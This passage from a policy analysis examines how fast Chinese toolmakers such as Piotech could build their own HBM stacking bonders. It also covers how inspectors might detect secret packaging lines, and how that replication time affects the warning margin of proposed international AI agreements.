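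Later news supported the optimistic reading for wafer-to-wafer bonding. In its prospectus that December, Piotech described its first wafer-to-wafer hybrid bonder as in industrial use and a faster version as in trials. The Chinese stockbroker 东吴证券 (2026) reported that by April 2026 the first machine had won repeat orders, reached volume production and passed tests at other customers. The faster version passed its customer trials later that year, according to a machine-written summary of Piotech's results by the investor-data company Quartr. So the low revenue in early 2025 was misleading, probably because revenue depended on when customers accepted a small number of machines.

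The die-to-wafer bonder matters more for HBM, but its progress is less clear. It was in customer trials in December 2025, and there seems to be no public confirmation that it passed. An outsider in September 2025 could have correctly predicted that Piotech would soon have a successful bonder, but more than a year later would still not know whether it had one that could stack HBM.

The investment can't explain much of Piotech's progress, since the first wafer-to-wafer machine was in industrial use only three months later. The investment was good evidence of what the state wanted, but the list of products and customers was a better guide to how far the company had got.

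### Why there is so much to read

Much of this is public because Piotech is listed. The investment needed a shareholder vote partly because Piotech's general manager also manages a partnership that holds shares in the subsidiary for its employees. Under the exchange's rules, that made Piotech's own contribution a related-party deal whose terms it had to publish. If the fund had put the same money into an unlisted toolmaker, outsiders might have learned little beyond the shareholders' names.

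Companies disclose still more when they raise money. When Piotech applied to sell RMB 4.6 billion of new shares, the Shanghai exchange asked detailed questions about its projects and finances, and the public reply from Piotech's auditor in December 2025 ran to 75 pages. After selling the shares at RMB 576 each, Piotech published a notice in July 2026 saying it would sometimes pay project costs from its own cash and reimburse itself from the proceeds.

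Investors also reward good news, so companies have a reason to announce every trial and describe it favorably. As with Quick Intelligent's filings, the directors' legal liability discourages outright lies but not vague terms such as "industrial use".

A company can also disclose less without trying to hide anything. In its December 2025 prospectus, Piotech gave the status of most of its machines, including whether they were in trials. Four months later, the product tables in its annual report summary listed the same bonders without their status. Piotech dropped the status of its deposition machines too, so it was probably just shortening the tables, but someone watching only the bonders might have suspected secrecy.

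### What a secret programme would still need

A secret programme would not need to impress investors. The state could run it in an unlisted company or a research institute, keep it out of trade shows, and buy the finished machines without a tender. Most of the signs in the table would then be much weaker, but the programme would still need parts, engineers and a memory maker to test the machines with.

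Parts purchases would be the easiest sign to hide, especially if the state ordered them through a company that already bought motors and sensors for ordinary die bonders. Recruiting engineers who had run HBM lines would be harder to hide, because former employers and prosecutors eventually notice some of these job changes, as they did in the South Korean leak cases.

The work would probably be hardest to hide at the memory maker. Few companies make DRAM, so inspectors would know where to look. Qualification also takes months, during which operators, maintenance staff and visiting suppliers could all see an unfamiliar machine. Missing wafers wouldn't reveal it, though, because the 8,000 dies in the earlier comparison of two bonder settings would come from only about 14 wafers, too few to stand out in a factory that processes hundreds of thousands a month. Inspectors would have to visit the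 line or talk to people who worked there.

Plans for large production lines are also hard to keep quiet. In July 2026, *Samsung weighs Besi's Korean rivals for 50-bonder hybrid bonding line* (Wang, 2026) reported that Samsung was preparing a line with about 50 hybrid bonders while still negotiating prices. Samsung presumably didn't want competing suppliers to read about its plans, but several of them had to know about the line. A state with a single domestic supplier would have fewer people to keep quiet, and could threaten them with harsher penalties than losing an order.

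Secrecy would also slow the work down. A hidden toolmaker would have fewer customers and so would discover fewer of the faults in its machines. It might struggle to attract good engineers, too. After the 2025 investment, employee partnerships were due to hold about 19% of Piotech Jianke, which could become very valuable if the company did well. A secret programme would have to offer high salaries instead.

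A state might therefore prefer to develop the machine openly and hide only what it uses the machine for. Piotech's bonders have many uses besides HBM, so a government could let the company build dozens for those uses, then quietly move some to an HBM line. Inspectors would already know the machines existed, but they would need to track where each one was.

### A small factory beside a large one

A bonder factory is easy to overlook because it is small and looks much like a printer factory from the outside. By the earlier estimate, a factory making 40 bonders a year needs only about 5,400 square metres. Piotech Jianke's registered address is a single building in an industrial zone in Haining, near Shanghai, though the company may also use other sites. Its total assets at the end of 2024 were RMB 428 million ($60 million).

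A large memory fab typically costs more than $10 billion and needs huge clean rooms, its own water treatment and perhaps 100 megawatts of electricity. Satellite images can show one under construction years before it makes a chip.

But the state could put the bonders inside a known fab, where neither satellite images nor power records would reveal them. If each of the 50 machines in a line like Samsung's took up 20 square metres, including the space around it, the line would fit into 1,000 square metres. At 10 kilowatts each, the machines would draw half a megawatt, or 0.5% of what the fab uses.

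The memory itself could also be hard to spot. A fab is difficult to hide, but outsiders can't easily tell what it is making. Producing the 10 million stacks a year in the earlier example would take about 20,000 wafers a month, only 6% of the capacity that analysts expect CXMT to have at the end of 2026.

### False alarms

Ordinary makers of die bonders produce many of the same signs. Bonders for phone cameras need accurate stages and lenses. LED bonders place tiny dies very quickly, so their makers buy fast motors and hire motion-control engineers. Some bonders for power chips press hard while heating, so their makers need heaters and force sensors. All these companies file patents, apply for subsidies and exhibit at trade shows.

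Suppose a country has 40 makers of precision bonders, and two of them are secretly working on HBM. If 90% of makers with an HBM project buy high-grade stages, and 60% of the others do too, about 25 companies would buy them. Only about 7% of those buyers would be working on HBM.

Now suppose inspectors also learn which companies are testing a bonder with a memory maker. Assume 80% of the companies working on HBM are doing this, but only 2% of the others. If the two signs are independent, about two companies would show both, and each would have roughly a 76% chance of working on HBM. The numbers are invented to illustrate why one unusual sign can be stronger evidence than several common ones. Memory makers also test ordinary die bonders for packaging phone memory, so the 2% may be too low, and inspectors would need to know what kind of bonder was being tested.

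A machine is most suspicious if it can pick up dies 30 to 50 micrometres thick, heat them by about 200°C in a second or two, and place them within 2 micrometres, because LED and power-chip bonders rarely need all three abilities. Specialised parts can be misleading evidence, though. Piotech, for example, buys aluminium nitride heaters from Kematek (珂玛科技), in which it owns a small stake. The heaters are almost certainly for its deposition machines, which need to heat wafers evenly. But thermocompression bonders use the same kind of heater, so an inspector who knew that Piotech also makes bonders might think it was developing a thermocompression machine.

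Large investments are also easy to misread. Piotech's board approved the bonding investment at the same meeting as the RMB 4.6 billion share sale. TrendForce's *Multi-Billion Boost Powers China’s 2025 Chip Equipment Drive* (2025) correctly interpreted the share sale as a sign that Chinese deposition machines were moving into large-scale production. Someone who assumed all the money was for bonding would have overestimated the national fund's RMB 450 million elevenfold.

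A toolmaker's growth is also a weak sign while the whole industry is expanding. Hsiao links Hanmi's expansion to the worldwide boom in AI chips, and a Chinese maker could expand for equally ordinary reasons. Naura's agreement to buy a hybrid-bonding company is not clear evidence either, since foreign companies such as ASML are also pursuing the technology, according to Hsiao. It would be much stronger evidence if a DRAM maker had stopped buying bonders from abroad and was placing repeat orders with a domestic supplier.

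## What replication time means for an AI agreement

If China began breaking an AI agreement today, a check that tracked only foreign packaging machines would probably leave other countries about 15 months to spare. That margin would disappear around March 2028 if Chinese toolmakers kept improving their bonders. Against a state with no bonder programme, the check could stay useful for longer. These figures assume that other countries would need nine months to notice and a year to respond, and both numbers are guesses.

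### What existing proposals assume

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban large training runs and track AI chips from the factory to the data centre. Scher and colleagues argue that the chip supply chain would be fairly easy to monitor and "hard to clandestinely replicate", though they note that China's emerging supply chain already produces some notable AI chips. Their evidence, which does not cover bonders or grinders, is that TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, two or three companies dominate HBM, and only ASML makes EUV scanners.

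The draft's rules cover packaging machines. Anyone selling or transferring one for AI chips would need the consent of the treaty's Executive Council, whose only initial members would be the United States and China. This applies to sales within a country too, so Quick would need American consent to sell an HBM bonder to CXMT. Inspectors would monitor HBM production and packaging, and a factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The draft also restricts research into making AI chips and their components, which might include work on better bonders.

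The rules are stricter for machines than for chips. An AI chip is useful for only a few years, but a machine can keep producing for many more. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join the agreement, build up its chip industry and then leave.

The draft defines this equipment by what people use it for, so the rules might not cover a bonder for optical modules even if it could stack memory. The full list would go in an annex, which could instead define bonders by what they can do, such as handle dies 50 micrometres thick and heat them within a second or two. It is also unclear whether the rule on transfers would apply to a memory maker that built its own bonders.

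An earlier report from the same institute, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), puts more weight on lithography. Fewer than 20 factories make cutting-edge AI chips, and Scher and Thiergart think that tracking critical equipment could probably prevent secret production for years, unless another way of making the chips became viable. Their example is the EUV scanner, which is a much safer choice to track than a bonder. A state might spend billions of dollars on breaking an agreement, so they want checks that make this many times more expensive, though they accept that weaker checks can help in combination. A packaging check alone falls far short of that standard, because forty bonders cost only about $80 million.

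*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that only two include export controls on equipment for chip factories. Koopmanschap and Barten consider secret factories for frontier AI chips infeasible today because the factories are too large and complex. They expect this to change as dangerous AI needs less computing power, and suggest tracking the equipment as well as the chips.

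They also expect secret chip factories to remain easier to find than secret data centres, which is plausible for a whole factory but not for a packaging line. By their figures, a data centre with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips covers about 2,000 square metres and draws 10 megawatts, and satellites may miss anything smaller. The line of 50 bonders in the previous section would cover 1,000 square metres and draw half a megawatt. Inspectors would therefore have to rely more on records and visits for packaging than for the rest of the supply chain.

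Other proposals cover toolmakers in less detail. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China regulate AI together. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who contributed to the scenario, says the chip supply is easy to control because so few factories can make AI chips. The rules listed in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* apply to chip factories, their customers and data centres, but do not mention toolmakers.

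*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers a state that makes chips on undeclared machines, either in a secret factory or in a hidden room of a declared one. Inspectors could check the building's design and monitor what the factory buys and what its suppliers sell. But monitoring sales works only if suppliers report them honestly, and inspectors could not assume that a toolmaker working for the cheating state would do so.

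### The warning margin

The warning margin is the time other countries have to spare:

warning margin = replication time remaining − detection time − response time

Replication time here runs from when a state starts breaking the agreement until it has a working fleet of its own machines. Detection time runs from the same start until others are confident enough to act, and response time is how long they then need to stop the programme or protect themselves. The margin is replication time minus detection and response time, so if it is negative, the state gets its fleet before others can stop it or protect themselves.

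Suppose a state needs 48 months to build a fleet of chip-packaging machines, and others need 9 months to detect the effort and 12 to respond. That leaves a margin of 48 − 9 − 12 = 27 months. If the state did 24 months of the work before signing the agreement, the margin falls to 24 − 9 − 12 = 3 months. Halving the remaining work cuts the margin by almost 90%, because detection and response take as long as before.

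States have good reason to do such work early, since it breaks no rules until they sign an agreement. The AI Futures Project has modelled a similar problem with chips. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the project's estimate that China could hide 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it started a year before a deal.

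The table applies the formula to several cases, using the central estimates from earlier sections where they exist. All figures are in months.

| Case | Replication time left | Detection | Response | Warning margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No work done before signing | 48 | 9 | 12 | 27 |
| 24 months of work done before signing | 24 | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| The same, with foreign machines to compare against | 18 | 9 | 12 | −3 |
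| Forty foreign bonders already hidden | 3 | 9 | 12 | −18 |
| China's thermocompression bonders, from December 2026 | 36 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| A state with toolmakers but no programme, working in secret | 60 | 24 | 12 | 24 |

Replication could take 24 to 60 months. If detection could take 3 to 24 months and response 6 to 24, and the three times are independent, China's margin is probably between −8 and 40 months, so it would be unwise to assume it is positive.

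What counts as detection also depends on the state. China develops its bonders openly, so inspectors would have to notice bonders going to undeclared HBM lines rather than discover a secret programme. Unless the agreement restricted ordinary work on bonders, China's margin would shrink by about a month every month without anyone breaking a rule.

Cutting a month from detection or response helps as much as adding a month to replication time, and other countries have more control over it. Governments could agree beforehand on what evidence would trigger a response and what that response would be. But under the draft treaty, the Executive Council approves surprise inspections, and its decisions generally require consensus. If that rule applied to inspections, China or the United States could block an inspection of one of its own factories.

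A positive margin also does not guarantee that the response will work. Sanctions might have little effect on a state that already makes its own bonders and parts. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the response out of their analysis, and there seems to be no published estimate of how long a response would take.

### What stockpiled machines change

A stockpile of foreign machines can shorten replication because engineers can test their own machines against them. The table includes an assumed saving of six months, which turns a three-month margin into a three-month shortfall.

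A hidden stockpile of bonders can make replication unnecessary. Forty bonders would fit in a small warehouse, and a state that already knew how to run them might need only about three months to install them. A smaller stockpile would still matter, although the formula leaves out its output by treating production as all or nothing. Ten hidden bonders could make 2.5 million twelve-layer stacks a year, or about 4.4 million in the 21 months that others would need to detect and respond. That is enough for roughly 550,000 AI processors.

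A state could also stockpile the memory itself. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reports that Huawei stocked up on HBM and chip dies before US controls took effect. Knowing the location of every bonder in the world would not help an inspector find those stacks.

Stockpiled machines have limits. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that a chip factory also needs service engineers, spare parts and continual adjustment of its processes. Hanmi kept about 60 engineers at SK hynix, but a state running a secret line could not ask for any. The line's output would probably fall as parts wore out, unless the state had also stockpiled spares.

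Sales of foreign machines are also recorded. Hanmi knows how many bonders it sold to Chinese customers in 2024, even though outsiders do not. An agreement could require all members' toolmakers to hand over sales records covering several years before signing, and inspectors could then ask each buyer to show where its machines are. Some buyers would have resold or scrapped theirs, so inspectors should expect gaps, but knowing that ten bonders are missing would still give them a much better lead than suspecting that a stockpile exists.

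### Ways to design the check

An agreement could start with foreign machines and add further checks.

| What inspectors track | What they could catch | How a state could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign machines only | Missing or undeclared imports | Make its own machines |
| Domestic toolmakers as well | Domestic machines sent to undeclared lines | Use a secret toolmaker |
| Precision parts as well | Orders for bond heads and spares | Make the parts, or buy ordinary ones through other industries |
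| DRAM and logic factories as well | Memory or processors that go missing | Use stockpiled chips or a secret factory |

An agreement that covers only foreign machines is the cheapest design, because a few companies make most of the machines and already know who bought them. It suits a state with no toolmakers of its own. With China, it would be useful mainly in the first year or two, and to account for machines China has already imported. It needs South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and Singapore to take part, so a treaty between only the United States and China would not be enough.

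Each domestic toolmaker would declare every bonder above a certain capability, give it a serial number, and report where it went. Inspectors would visit the assembly halls and compare the number of machines with the number of bond heads the maker had bought or built. At least three Chinese companies have thermocompression bonders in trials, and Naura and Piotech sell hybrid bonders, so the initial list would be short. If this cut the detection time from nine months to three, the margin for China would rise from 15 months to 21.

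Toolmakers would dislike foreign inspectors near their designs, especially when they are suing one another over patents. Inspectors could reduce the problem by counting finished machines at the factory gate and testing only a few. But a factory that makes forty bonders a year is small enough to hide, so inspectors would also need to check the places where a secret toolmaker's machines would have to be installed.

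Complete bond heads and spares for foreign bonders are probably the only parts worth adding to the register of machines, because most of the rest have too many other uses.

Every bonder needs memory dies, which come from DRAM factories that are few and hard to hide. HBM dies have copper vias through the silicon, which other DRAM lacks, apart from some server memory. Inspectors could therefore count wafers at the machines that etch and fill the vias, then count how many reach declared stacking lines. If 20,000 such wafers left a factory each month and only 15,000 arrived, the missing 5,000 could supply about 2.5 million twelve-layer stacks a year, the whole output of the ten hidden bonders above.

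This design works no matter who made the bonders, so it would outlast the others. It is also much more intrusive, because inspectors would have to be inside the factories most of the time. But the draft treaty would already put HBM and logic production under monitoring, so adding packaging machines would take little extra work. A packaging check without that monitoring would miss a great deal.

### Why more checks may add little

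Suppose an agreement monitors sales of machines, sales of parts, and DRAM factories, and each check has a 40% chance of missing a secret HBM line. If the checks are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4³, or about 6%. But a state that builds its own bonders from its own parts evades both sales checks. If those two always fail together, they count as one check, and the chance rises to 0.4², or 16%. If the same programme also had a secret source of DRAM, all three could fail together, and the chance would be 40%, the same as with one check.

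China's chip programme could well weaken several checks at once. Naura makes etching and cleaning machines as well as hybrid bonders, so its progress affects logic, memory and packaging. Lithography is the hardest part to replace, but China is working on that too. Semafor, summarising a Reuters investigation, reports that former ASML engineers working under fake names built China's EUV prototype, and that the project aims to produce working chips by 2028. That date is a target, and most forecasts for commercial machines are much later. But the project shows that a state can recruit experienced people and keep a large effort quiet for some time.

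A state can work on scanners, memory and bonders at the same time, so the slowest of them determines when it has a complete supply chain. If scanners take ten years and bonders take three, blocking foreign bonders doesn't make the total longer than ten years. Scher and colleagues estimate that rebuilding a dismantled AI supply chain might take a decade or more, and bonders would be a small part of that.

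Packaging matters most when a state already has processor dies but lacks memory. IFP reports that TSMC made more than three million advanced dies for Chinese AI efforts, sometimes in breach of US rules. If each finished processor combined two of those dies with eight stacks of HBM, using all the dies would take 12 million stacks, more than forty bonders could produce in a year. Bonders could then be the main bottleneck, and a three-year delay in building them would be valuable.

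### Whether denial speeds up domestic production

The best argument for a short-lived check is that the agreement itself may be short-lived. Astral Codex Ten notes that the New START nuclear treaty expired in 2026 after Russia's war in Ukraine had disrupted it, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A three-year delay could cover a large part of an AI agreement's life.

Three years could also be long enough for better checks to become available. Scher and colleagues expect it to take another two to five years to develop secure mechanisms inside AI chips that could eventually let inspectors monitor the chips remotely. Until then, inspectors need to know where the chips are, and limiting secret production makes that easier. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues more broadly that strict control of even one part of the AI supply chain can be useful.

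The check would also raise a violator's costs. Bonders are cheap, but a state forced to use poor ones would waste scarce memory. In the earlier example, a packaging yield of 35% instead of 70% doubled the number of DRAM wafers the state needed. A domestic programme also risks discovery, since the state has to hire engineers and test machines in a memory factory. Tracking a market this small would cost inspectors little, so the check doesn't have to last long to be worthwhile.

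Opponents can reply that a ban creates the industry it is meant to prevent. Chinese bonder makers have money, prototypes and engineers, but they lack memory makers willing to rely on their machines. A ban would give them those customers, and any working bonder they developed would remain after the ban was lifted. After earlier controls, YMTC similarly turned to domestic suppliers, and China's share of the market for polishing machines rose sharply. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) summarises a Nikkei Asia article about Chinese chip companies tracing the origin of everything they bought so that they could replace foreign suppliers.

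Suppose Chinese memory makers would take six years to switch to domestic bonders if they could keep buying from Hanmi, but only three if they could not. A ban at the start of 2027 would then give China its own fleet by 2030 instead of 2033. An agreement that began in 2030 would have no replication time left if there had been a ban, and 36 months, with a margin of 15 months, if there had not. But without the ban, Chinese factories would also have spent three years buying good foreign bonders and making more HBM with them.

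Denial can redirect investment instead of speeding up domestic production. TechPowerUp, a hardware news site, reports that US controls on advanced chipmaking equipment pushed Chinese investment towards older kinds of chips, and that China is on course to make 39% of the world's output of these chips by 2027. Companies invested where they could still get machines. Beijing also wanted self-reliance before the controls, so some of the later progress would have happened anyway. Bonders look more like polishers than scanners because Chinese companies can already build them, so a ban on bonders would probably speed up domestic production more than it would redirect investment.

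An agreement could track machines without denying them, however. It could let Hanmi keep selling to Chinese factories that accept inspections, up to the number of bonders they need for their declared output. Those factories would have less reason to take a risk on domestic machines, and inspectors would have a record of every bonder. If China left the agreement, it would keep the machines but could lose Hanmi's spare parts and engineers.

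The draft treaty is less generous, since it would require American consent for any sale of packaging machines to China, with no presumption that Washington would give it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) also favours export controls that keep the supply chain concentrated. At a minimum, it recommends selling equipment only to countries likely to accept inspections later. It argues that new chips are easier to track when they come from only a few sources, and that inspectors would then have fewer factories to monitor.

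That is a good reason to deny machines to a state with no toolmakers, since a ban would have little domestic industry to accelerate. If China has joined the agreement and accepted inspections, tracked sales look better, because China is probably only about three years from having its own fleet and inspectors can account for imported bonders more easily than for domestic ones. If China is outside any agreement, tracked sales would bring no inspections in return, so the case for denial is stronger.

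### When to review the check

An agreement that relied on packaging machines for warning would need regular reviews of how much warning they still gave. At signing, inspectors could test the best domestic bonders on real memory dies and record their speed, accuracy and yield. They could repeat the tests every year on machines they chose themselves, because a toolmaker that wanted to understate its abilities could submit a bad one.

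The start of serious trials on real HBM dies should trigger a review within six months, and inspectors should by then be registering every domestic bonder. By the central estimates, China is about 36 months from a fleet when those trials begin, but only about 12 months away once a bonder has qualified and no longer depends on foreign parts. Others need 21 months to detect and respond, so a review at that later point would come nine months too late.

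A repeat order from the same memory maker should trigger another review. From then on, the agreement should treat domestic bonders as working capacity and rely on inspections of stacking lines and DRAM factories instead of foreign sales records.

For an agreement signed in early 2027, the first full review should come by the end of that year, a few months before China's margin reaches zero on the central estimate. That could be too late, because on the low estimate the margin reaches zero in March 2027. Barnett argues that there are no clear points of no return in losing control of AI, and that governments should act early instead of waiting for certainty. By that reasoning, the parties should plan around the low estimate and relax the rules if Chinese bonders turn out worse than expected.

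Reviews should also reconsider how many bonders are enough to matter. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train an AI of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, about 13 bonders could support as much dangerous training next year as 40 can now, and four or five could do so the year after. A state could build that few sooner than it could build 40. The treaty restricts research to slow this trend, but inspectors would need to check whether the restrictions were working.

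Finally, the members would have to decide in advance what happens if they disagree about a review. The draft treaty lets the head of its technical body make some urgent changes for thirty days, including to the limits on training and chip cluster size, but not to the monitoring of chip production. Either the United States or China could veto a permanent change. It would be safer to write the stricter inspections into the treaty from the start, have them begin automatically when trials or repeat orders occur, and require both countries' consent to postpone them.
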